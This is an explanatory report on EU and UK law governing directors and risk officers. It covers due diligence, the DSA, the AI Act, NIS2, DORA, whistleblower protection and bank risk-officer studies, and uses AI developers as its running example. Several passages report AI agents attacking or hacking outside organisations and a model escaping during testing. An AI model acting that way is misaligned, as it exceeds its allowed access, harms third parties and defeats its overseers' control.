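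## What does the due diligence directive ask of directors?

The due diligence directive makes companies find and deal with harm to people and the environment, but it doesn't require a risk officer or give directors duties of their own. Two articles in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have made directors responsible for this work, but national governments succeeded in having both removed.

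### Two duties for directors

In every member state, directors owe their company a duty of care and must act in its best interest. Article 25 of the proposal would have required them, as part of that duty, to consider how their decisions affected human rights, the climate and the environment in the short, medium and long term. National rules on breaches of directors' duties would have applied to directors who failed to do so.

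Article 26 was more practical. It would have required directors to set up and oversee the company's due diligence, report on it to the "board of directors", and adapt the company's strategy to the harms that due diligence found. The proposal defined "director" broadly enough to include a chief executive without a board seat, and used "board of directors" for the body that supervises the executives, so Article 26 would have obliged executives to keep that body informed.

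Suppose an AI developer hires a contractor whose staff label violent images, and the work traumatises some of them. Under Article 26, the developer's executives would have had to have someone look for such harm, report it to the supervising directors, and reconsider any prices or deadlines that made the harm worse. But the executives would have written the report themselves, and a compliance officer who thought it too favourable would have had no right to address the board.

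Both articles applied only to companies formed under the law of a member state. They would not have covered the directors of an American parent company, but the directors of its Irish subsidiary would have owed both duties if the subsidiary was large enough.

### The case for and against

The Commission argued that due diligence would be effective only if directors were responsible for it, and that international standards already gave them this responsibility. Brabant (2022), in *Enforcing Due Diligence Obligations*, agreed that the duty of care would strengthen accountability. He thought the duty, together with a proposed link between directors' pay and climate obligations, would make directors run their companies with stakeholders' interests in mind.

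According to E3G's *NGO Recommendations on EUs CSDDD*, Article 26 would also stop compliance departments from working in isolation. For a risk officer, this is the best argument for the article, because compliance staff can discover that a supplier's workers are exhausted, but only executives can decide to pay the supplier more or give it longer to deliver.

Article 25 had less support, even among people who wanted a strong law. E3G thought it gave only "lip service" to sustainability, because directors merely had to "take into account" the consequences of their decisions. A board could have discussed the harm and recorded the discussion without changing its plans. IHRB's *Director Duties and Board Oversight* recommended that the Commission clarify whether "long-term" extended to future generations.

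It was also unclear who would enforce Article 25. The proposal left this to national company law, under which directors generally owe their duty of care to the company. An injured worker at a supplier would usually have no claim against the directors, and shareholders who had profited from the decision would have little reason to sue. Agostini and Corgatelli (2022) pointed out that the 27 national systems differ considerably in what directors owe and who can enforce it and how. The same neglect could therefore have led to a lawsuit in some countries but not in others.

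The evidence behind the proposal was weak too. Pandya's *Good Intention, but a Bad Approach* traces the new governance rules to a July 2020 study for the Commission by the accountancy firm EY. EY argued that listed European companies were too focused on the short term, mainly because they were paying out more to shareholders and investing less. Critics, including several Harvard professors, replied that EY had ignored the new capital that companies raise from shareholders. They also accused it of confusing short-term thinking with harm to outsiders. The second criticism is especially damaging, because a company can profit from polluting a river for decades, and getting its directors to plan for the longer term would not help the people downstream.

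The Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, twice gave the impact assessment a negative opinion in 2021. It saw no convincing evidence that European companies were neglecting sustainability, and found it unclear why directors needed duties on top of the company's. The Commission went ahead after one of its vice-presidents agreed, but it dropped the most far-reaching duties and tied the rest more closely to due diligence.

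The board's question is hard to answer for Article 25, which would have added a vague duty to a system that already had courts, fines and shareholders. Article 26 is easier to defend because it would have settled who has to do the work, which a duty on "the company" leaves open.

### How the articles disappeared

The Council of the European Union's note *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) sets out the governments' negotiating position. They deleted Article 25 because they considered it an inappropriate interference with national law and feared it might undermine directors' duty to act in the company's best interest. They also deleted Article 26, citing the variety of governance systems in Europe and companies' freedom to organise their internal affairs.

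The directive as adopted keeps only part of Article 26 in its article on company policies, although the note also says that the main elements moved there. When a company updates its due diligence policy, it must take account of the harms it has identified and the measures it has taken. Article 26 would have required directors to adapt the corporate strategy itself and to report to the board. The article on company policies mentions neither directors nor a report.

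Directors' duties were still in dispute when negotiations with the European Parliament began in June 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Human Rights and the Environment* (2023). The negotiators reached a deal at their fifth meeting, on 13 December. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which summarises the deal, records that both articles were removed, as the governments wanted. Several governments then refused to support even this version. The directive that passed in June 2024 covered fewer companies and also left out the two articles.

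The adopted directive also contains no rule on directors' pay. The Commission had proposed that companies take their climate duties into account when setting certain bonuses, but governments deleted the provision because they regarded pay as a matter for companies and their shareholders. According to the European Parliament's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2023), the Parliament wanted a stronger version, in which companies with more than 1,000 employees would link part of directors' variable pay to the climate plan.

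### What the 2024 directive kept

Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires companies to build due diligence into all their relevant policies and risk management systems. Each company must have a due diligence policy that describes its approach, includes a code of conduct and explains how it puts both into practice. It must consult its employees and their representatives before adopting the policy, and review the policy at least every 24 months.

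Article 7 does not require any particular person to write, approve or monitor the policy. A company could comply by giving the job to a senior executive who reports to the board or to a junior lawyer in the purchasing department.

In practice, directors still have to get involved. To prevent harm, a company must, where relevant, change its business plan, overall strategy, or the way it buys, designs and distributes products. In most companies only the management body can approve changes on that scale. Under national company law, directors are also generally expected to make sure their company obeys the law. A compliance officer can use both points to argue for a place on the board's agenda, since the directive does not provide one.

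The directive does mention powers and resources in two places. First, a company from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in a member state where it operates, and give that representative the powers and resources needed to cooperate with regulators. The representative can be an outside firm and does not have to monitor risk. Second, a parent that is a pure holding company can obtain an exemption if it designates an EU subsidiary to carry out its duties. The subsidiary must then have the legal authority to obtain information from the rest of the group. A risk officer would want the same kind of authority, but this provision gives it to the subsidiary rather than to an individual.

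Outside complaints may help a compliance officer more. Companies must accept them from affected people, trade unions and, on environmental harm, civil society groups. If a complaint is well founded, the harm legally counts as identified and the company must act on it, so colleagues can no longer dismiss the problem as the compliance department's opinion. Companies must also let people report concerns anonymously or confidentially, and anyone with objective grounds for suspecting a breach can report it directly to the national regulator.

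### The board's role in the climate plan

Until 2026, the directive's only reference to boards was in Article 22, which required large companies to adopt a plan for making their business compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The plan had to describe the role of the company's "administrative, management and supervisory bodies" in relation to it.

The Parliament had asked for almost the same description in its negotiating position, which the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets beside the other institutions' texts. It had also wanted directors to be responsible for overseeing the climate obligations, but the adopted directive kept only the description of the board's role. A company whose board had no role could apparently have complied by disclosing that, although few would have wanted to.

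### What Omnibus I changed

The EU adopted the Omnibus I directive in February 2026 to reduce the burden on business. It deleted Article 22 and with it the reference to boards. The directive entered into force on 18 March, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* (2026). The table shows how the main provisions changed from the proposal to the current text.

| Subject | Proposal, 2022 | Directive as adopted, 2024 | After Omnibus I, 2026 |
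|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty of care | Extends to human rights, climate and environment | No rule | No rule |
| Who sets up and oversees due diligence | Directors | The company | The company |
| Review of the due diligence policy | Yearly | At least every two years | At least every two years |
| Check on whether measures work | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every five years |
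| Climate plan | Required, with a link to some bonuses | Required, with a description of the board's role | Not required |
| EU companies covered | Over 500 employees and €150 million turnover; lower thresholds in high-impact sectors | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |

The change from yearly to five-yearly checks matters most to those who do the monitoring. A yearly check gives a risk officer a regular occasion to report bad news, whereas the directors may change between five-yearly checks. However, a company must also repeat the check after any significant change, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe its measures no longer work or new risks have arisen. A well-documented warning from a risk officer could supply those grounds.

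Omnibus I also replaced the duty to end a business relationship as a last resort with a duty to suspend it, where the law governing the relationship allows. Companies need not suspend the relationship if doing so would cause clearly worse harm than it prevents. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law. The rules apply a year later, and the first annual statements will cover financial years starting in 2030.

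The Commission must report by July 2031 on whether the higher thresholds need revising, and in particular on whether the directive should again cover companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

### Which AI developers are in scope?

The directive covers companies from outside the EU if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Unlike for European companies, the number of people they employ does not matter. The Commission explained in 2022 that there was no agreed method for counting a foreign company's employees, and that France had struggled with the problem under its own due diligence law. The ultimate parent of a group can meet the threshold with the group's combined figures.

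The largest technology companies are clearly big enough for the directive to apply. Amazon reported sales of about $41 billion in Germany alone for 2024. That year, Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about $102 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned about $38 billion in Europe. Microsoft earned about $137 billion outside the United States in its 2025 financial year, and would meet the revenue threshold if a little over 1% of that came from the EU.

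It is harder to say whether OpenAI and Anthropic are in scope, because that depends on how much of their revenue comes from the EU. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, so it would have passed the threshold if roughly a seventh came from the EU. In February 2026 Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, and at that rate it would need about an eighth. Both shares are plausible for companies that sell worldwide. A company must exceed the threshold two years running, and its turnover is measured in the year before the last financial year. Whether a company is in scope when the rules start to apply will therefore probably depend on its turnover in 2026 and 2027.

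Mistral AI, the best-known European developer, has far fewer than 5,000 employees, so it is very likely outside the directive's scope. Oddly, the employee test could exempt a French developer with 3,000 employees and €2 billion in EU sales, while an American competitor with the same staff and sales would have to comply in full.

Even for a company in scope, the directive covers only some of the harm that AI can cause. It covers the company's own group, its suppliers and some of its distributors. An AI developer's suppliers include contractors who label data, factories that make chips and mines that supply metals to those factories. The directive does not cover what customers do with the product, because governments deliberately left the use of products and services out of the chain of activities in 2022.

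A risk officer could therefore use the directive to demand better conditions for data workers, or to question how much water a new data centre will take from a dry region. It would help little in delaying the release of a model that might let a customer build a biological weapon. The officer could argue that running the model on the company's own servers is part of its own operations, but this would be difficult because the directive excludes customers' use.

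### Reporting on the board's role

The EU's rules on sustainability reporting still cover boards. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to describe the role of their administrative, management and supervisory bodies in sustainability matters, and the expertise those bodies have or can call on. The first reporting standards, from 2023, also required companies to disclose who informs these bodies about harm and due diligence, and how often. The Commission has since begun simplifying the standards.

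These rules cover more companies than the due diligence directive. After Omnibus I, they apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026).

Reporting does not give anyone a right to be heard. A company could report that its directors receive one short briefing a year without breaking any rule. But the disclosure lets investors and journalists compare boards. It can also help an officer whose reports stop at the chief executive. If the company has published that its directors receive quarterly reports on harm, the officer can point out that the statement is false.

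### Germany's human rights officer

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act has covered large companies since 2023 and those with at least 1,000 employees in the country since 2024. Amazon, which employs tens of thousands of people there, is well above that threshold. Section 4 requires a company to determine who is responsible for monitoring its risk management, for example by appointing a human rights officer. Senior management must ask about that person's work regularly, and at least once a year.

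The duty to ask is unusual. Under the DSA, a platform's head of compliance has to decide when a problem is serious enough to raise. In Germany, managers have to ask the officer, who can then report bad news without appearing to make trouble. The managers also cannot easily claim later that nobody told them. The officer's position is otherwise weak. The German act gives the officer no special protection against dismissal and no power to stop a contract. In the act, "senior management" means the executives, so a warning need not reach the supervisory board.

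The act may not last in its present form. In 2025 Germany's governing parties agreed to replace it with a law that implements the EU directive. That September the cabinet approved a bill that would abolish companies' duty to publish reports under the act and limit fines to serious breaches. The due diligence duties would remain in place until the act is replaced.

EU law probably allows Germany to keep requiring the officer. The directive prevents member states from departing from several of its articles, including those on identifying harm and on periodic checks. Article 7, on building due diligence into risk management, is not one of them, so national law can be stricter there. The better view is that the harmonised rules on periodic checks govern what a company must check and how often, and leave Germany free to require that a particular person be in charge of the checks. A company might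 still object that a compulsory officer interferes with those rules.

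## What happens when the management body ignores the risk officer?

Suppose that two weeks before a release, the risk officer at a large AI developer warns the board in writing that the new model can find and exploit security flaws and that its safeguards against misuse fail too often. The directors discuss the warning for ten minutes, note it in the meeting record and approve the release.

None of the three instruments obliges a management body to follow its risk officer's advice, so directors do not break EU law simply by disagreeing. Consequences arise only if going ahead breaches another duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The warning then becomes evidence, because the Commission can fine a company under the DSA or the AI Act only for an intentional or negligent breach. A company with the warning in its board papers will struggle to argue that it could not have known.

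### Fines on the company

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act (general-purpose models) | Due diligence directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes fines | The Commission, for systemic-risk duties | The Commission | National regulators |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of net worldwide turnover |
| Strongest other measure | Temporary suspension of the service | Recall of the model | Depends partly on national law |
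| Fines announced by early December 2026 | X, Temu and AliExpress | None | None, as the duties start in July 2029 |

Only the Commission can enforce the DSA's systemic-risk duties, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. The 6% ceiling on fines applies to any breach of the act's "relevant provisions", according to Prighter's *Article 74 Fines*. Article 41 is presumably one of them, so a platform could be liable for an understaffed compliance function even if nobody had traced harm to it.

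The Commission can impose daily penalties on a platform that ignores its decision. Peers (2026) puts the maximum at 5% of worldwide annual turnover per day, while *Article 76*, an unofficial guide to that provision of the DSA, puts it at 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €100 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be €5 billion a day on the first reading and about €14 million on the second. The second is more plausible, because the first would use up a whole year's turnover in 20 days.

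The AI Act's maximum fine is lower, and lawmakers left it unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the code of practice, but the provision does not specify whether they raise or lower the fine. A signatory that had followed the code could ask for leniency, but if it had promised to release only models with acceptable risk and then ignored its own risk officer, the promise might count against it.

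A fine may be a weak deterrent. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales, or roughly $390 million on OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. An executive competing closely with rivals might accept that risk to avoid a long delay. Withdrawing the model altogether would cost far more, so a risk officer who wants to change the directors' minds should probably raise withdrawal before fines.

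The due diligence directive adds little to this warning, since it does not cover what customers do with a product. It would matter if the officer had warned about exhausted data workers instead, although Omnibus I has reduced the legal risk to the company. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) notes that the 2024 text required member states to set their maximum fine at 5% of turnover or more, whereas they now cannot set it above 3%. A company also cannot be fined for leaving a less significant harm until later. Omnibus I also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so injured workers have to rely on national law for compensation.

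### What the Commission has punished so far

None of the first three DSA fines was for a breach of Article 41. The fines were €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*).

The AliExpress case comes closest to a governance failure. The Commission fined the marketplace for failing to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal products. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspect listings and that it judged its moderation by a single flattering metric. Its own tests showed that dangerous goods stayed online for weeks after being flagged. A compliance function with any influence should have been able to bring these problems to the directors, who must ensure adequate resources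 under Article 41. The Commission did not need to ask whether anyone had tried, because poor mitigation was enough for a fine.

A fine can strengthen the compliance function's position with the management body. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan from Temu. The plan includes a new risk analysis, "reliable metrics" and a review of the limits of its content moderation, with an interim assessment due within four months. A head of compliance who had asked for better metrics before the fine could now cite that deadline when repeating the request.

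Meta's case looks more like an ignored warning. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary finding that the company had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites the company's own documents as part of the evidence and reports that Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over the first four annual risk assessments. Meta's directors have to review its risk policies every year, so they should have had several chances to ask why. Meta can still contest the finding, and the public summary does not include what its compliance officers advised.

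Enforcement of the AI Act is at an earlier stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, to more than 30 companies according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and request access to the source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

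These powers make an internal warning more valuable. An officer's memo may have no effect when the board rejects it, but the AI Office could ask for it later, and the company could be fined for giving a misleading answer.

In September, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside organisations, a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

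Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't cover this case, a board could ignore a risk officer's warning about a dangerous test without risking a fine under the Act. The warning would carry legal weight only once the company was preparing to put the model on the market.

### Directors' duties in cybersecurity and finance

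None of the three laws sets a personal penalty for directors. The Commission came closest to holding a director personally liable when it treated Elon Musk as part of the provider of X, but it did so because he controlled the companies, not because of his conduct as a director. Governments removed directors' duties from the due diligence directive, so it does not hold directors personally responsible either.

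NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers companies in sectors such as energy, transport and digital services. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the company breaches its security duties. Directors must also take training, which should make it harder for them to claim they did not understand a warning.

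Under NIS2, if ordinary enforcement fails against an "essential" company, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from running it. The ban ends once the company has fixed the problem. Essential companies are mostly large ones in the most critical sectors. Social networks, online marketplaces and search engines generally fall into the lower "important" category, to which the ban does not apply.

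NIS2 leaves much of the detail to national law. Germany, for example, makes managers who breach these duties liable to their own company under ordinary company law. The main risk for a manager there is a claim from the company, which may be reluctant to sue a serving chief executive.

NIS2 does not list AI development as a sector, though it may cover a developer that also provides cloud computing or data centre services. The duty concerns the security of the company's own systems, so it would apply to a warning that thieves could steal the model but not to a warning that customers could use the model to attack others.

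The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, imposes similar requirements on banks, insurers and other financial companies. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk. The directors must decide how much risk the company will tolerate, approve its plans for outages, review the budget and keep their own knowledge up to date.

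DORA's wording closely resembles the DSA's. DORA requires a financial company's management body to "define, approve, oversee and be responsible for" its arrangements for managing technology risk. Article 41 of the DSA requires a platform's management body to "define, oversee and be accountable for" the arrangements that keep compliance independent. Under DORA, national authorities can also penalise individual members of the management body, subject to conditions in national law. The DSA has no similar provision, so any fine goes to the company.

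### When directors owe their company damages

Company law can make directors liable even where EU law does not. In the best-known European case, Siemens sued its former chief financial officer, Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, for failing to set up an effective compliance system. The company had paid bribes abroad through hidden accounts. In December 2013 a Munich court ordered him to pay Siemens €15 million.

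The court held that a management board must organise and supervise the company so that its staff do not break the law. If the danger is serious enough, the board must set up a compliance organisation designed to prevent harm. Neubürger could not avoid liability by arguing that other directors shared the responsibility. A director whose colleagues refuse to fix an inadequate system must object and, if necessary, take the matter to the supervisory board.

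The ruling helps risk officers because it makes their warnings legally risky for directors to ignore. A director who has read that the compliance team lacks the power to stop violations can no longer assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. German law also makes it easier for the company to win a claim against its directors, since they must prove that they acted with due care.

The threat of personal liability is smaller in practice. Neubürger appealed and later settled for €2.5 million. Insurance usually covers much of a director's liability, although managers of German stock corporations must pay at least part of the loss themselves. The ruling also concerned bribery, which is plainly illegal. If directors had considered good evidence and concluded that a model was safe enough, a court would probably be more reluctant to find a breach of duty, because German law protects well-informed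 business judgements.

It is also disputed whether a company can make its directors repay a fine. In February 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a company may recover a competition fine from the manager responsible. Recovery would put the manager's own money at risk, but it would also let the company pass on a punishment meant for it.

Many AI developers have their top boards outside Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring legal risk, or who consciously ignore red flags. These cases are hard to win, but in 2021 a Delaware court let one proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

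### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

The United Kingdom has the most complete system of personal accountability. Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the financial crisis, when regulators struggled to show which executive was responsible for a bank's failures. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019.

Regulators must approve each senior manager before they start, including the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the head of compliance. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks also keep a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in an area a manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, but it has to prove the failure. An earlier plan would have made managers prove their innocence, but Parliament dropped it before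 it took effect.

Under these rules, the board in the opening example would find it harder to ignore the risk officer. The head of research's statement would show who was responsible for the release, and the risk officer's memo would show what that person knew. A reasonable response to the warning might be to run more tests, restrict the release or record a convincing reason for going ahead. The risk officer would also be under scrutiny and have a strong reason to escalate an ignored warning.

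Two cases show how the regime works. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague he had recruited. He kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, formerly chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not properly checking whether a supplier was ready before the bank moved its customers to a new computer system. Many customers were then locked out of their accounts. Abarca's case resembles that of an executive who approves the launch of an AI system without good enough evidence that it is safe.

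Fines of this kind have been rare, so the regime's main effect must be on how managers behave beforehand. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey did not measure whether banks took fewer bad risks. In 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden, which it had come to see as too heavy.

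### Would personal liability drive good people away?

AI developers already compete for the few people who understand both dangerous models and corporate risk. Someone with those skills could do safety research without risking a personal fine, so a strict regime might leave the risk officer's job to people who have less expertise or are more willing to take risks. Directors might also turn down seats on the boards that most need them.

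Critics also argue that officers who fear liability may warn the board about everything, so that directors miss the warning that matters. Others may stop putting concerns in writing. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, using employees' internal messages about weak security as evidence. Security professionals objected that such cases would discourage frank discussion. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years.

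Supporters of personal liability can answer that it need not fall on the person who gives the warning. The British test requires only reasonable steps, and an officer who tested properly and took the result to the board would normally have met it. Some of the extra paperwork is also useful. FTI could not establish whether X's management had been actively involved in risk decisions, and a signed record of who decided what would have shown whether it had.

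This reply is persuasive as applied to directors and to executives who own a risk. If they can be fined for dismissing a sound warning, the officer gains influence without needing a veto. It is less persuasive as applied to the officer, who is worse off than before if they can be fined for a bad release but cannot delay it, and a capable candidate would be right to refuse the job.

### Taking the warning to the regulator

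A platform's head of compliance can contact the regulator as part of the job. Prighter's *Article 41 Compliance function* lists cooperation with the Commission as the officer's first task. But Article 41 does not expressly entitle the officer to report a dispute with the board on their own initiative, and an employer could claim that "cooperating" means only answering questions. The broader reading is better, because the task covers cooperation "for the purpose of this Regulation", which includes stopping breaches.

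The code of practice has no such task. It gives a promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities only as an example of healthy risk culture, so an AI developer's risk officer has to rely mainly on the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies that directive to breaches of the Act. The Commission confirmed in the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* that the protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026.

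A risk officer who reports a breach is protected against dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and other retaliation, according to Koivula and Koch, who work on AI policy and whistleblowing. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, the employer must prove that the punishment was unrelated to it. The officer need not be right about the breach, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe there was one. They can go straight to the authorities without first reporting internally, and the protection extends to directors.

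The DSA has no equivalent of Article 87 of the AI Act. A platform's officer may still be protected by the Whistleblower Directive if the report also concerns consumer protection or personal data, which the directive already covers.

According to Koivula and Koch, the directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, so a risk officer in San Francisco with an American contract would normally fall outside it. This could exclude many of the people at AI developers who see test results first. It is also unclear whether the directive protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. An officer who reported a danger like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face might have to argue that they were protected after losing their job.

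The AI Office has its own reporting channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people professionally connected to a provider, who can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Anonymity protects a risk officer less than an engineer in a large team. If the AI Office asks about a memo that perhaps five people have seen, the provider may be able to guess who reported it.

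The tool is also slow compared with a product launch. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says whether it can handle the case within fourteen working days, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, so an officer with two weeks until release might not learn whether the AI Office could act until after the model had come out.

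Going to the press is faster but riskier. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to respond properly in time, or if there is reason to believe the public is in imminent danger, for example of irreversible damage. An officer could rely on the second ground before a launch, but a court would then decide, perhaps years later, whether the fear had been reasonable.

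## What do banks and data protection officers show?

Banks have the longest experience of giving risk officers formal independence, and several research teams have compared the officers' position with their banks' results. Banks with strong risk staff generally lost less. But when American law required other banks to appoint a risk officer, their risk did not measurably fall. Data protection officers have stronger legal protection than the risk officers in those studies, but there is less evidence on whether companies follow their advice.

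### Strong risk staff and smaller losses

In 1994, about 40% of large American banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 they all had one, or someone with an equivalent job, so the title no longer separated careful banks from careless ones. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how much weight a bank gave to managing risk. It combines six facts:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer;
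- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether he or she is among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance;
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one.

The index covers 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli compared it with each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. That fall averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, a clear but not extreme difference, had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical method. For a bank with average tail risk, that would mean a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

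The effect is modest, but it also appeared during the financial crisis. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

It is hard to tell whether strong risk officers make banks safer. A cautious bank may hire a strong risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer may have changed nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk seems to last and to shape both its lending and its choice of staff.

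Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations in several ways. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting culture, and a higher index was still linked to lower risk. But a bank could still become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year. So they also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs after 1998, and again found lower risk. This method works only if the other banks' changes were related to the bank's risk solely through its own index, which is hard to be sure of because banks of similar size often face the same pressure from regulators and investors. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are probably true to some extent.

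The index also doesn't show which of its parts matters. Neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight had a significant link with tail risk when the two were tested separately and each bank was compared with itself over time. In the crisis years, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight, meaning directors who knew finance and met often. A well-paid risk officer may achieve little if the directors cannot understand the officer's warnings.

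### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

The index does not include the risk officer's reporting line. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares 2006 data on that reporting line with bank performance from July 2007 to December 2008. The full sample had 372 American banks, but only 85, mostly larger ones, disclosed enough about the reporting line.

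| Whom the risk officer reported to | Number of banks | Share return, compared with the other banks | Return on equity, compared with the other banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points higher | 7 to 10 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 percentage points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Shares in the 85 banks lost about 26% on average, so these differences are very large, and a reporting line alone is unlikely to have produced them. The result also rests on 13 banks, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of it.

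The comparison with the remaining 72 banks is odd too. According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy. If access to power helps, the six banks where the risk officer reported to the chief executive should have done better, but they did worse. Aebi and colleagues argue that chief executives pursue growth and so neglect the officer's warnings. But chief executives at the other banks presumably wanted growth as well, which suggests that something else was wrong at those six.

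The banks chose their reporting lines before the crisis, so the crisis could not have caused them. But cautious banks may have been more likely to choose a line to the board, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical way to rule this out.

Their findings on risk committees are more useful for anyone designing a rule. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns, but returns were better the more often the committee met. They estimate that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to make up for the disadvantage, whereas the average committee met about four times. A risk officer's seat on the bank's executive board made no significant difference to its share returns.

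They also warn that strong risk governance may reduce profits in normal years. An officer who turns down profitable business can seem to be costing the bank money for a decade before a crisis shows that the decision was right, and has to stay in the job until then.

### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already complied, and the rest had until 2015.

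*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares how risk changed in the two groups. The law required the banks that had to catch up to appoint someone, so their own caution cannot explain the appointments. The paper also compares banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the final results, which cover 2005 to 2018. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% showed significantly lower risk after a bank complied, which is no more than chance could produce. Another 14% showed significantly higher risk, and 83% showed no significant change.

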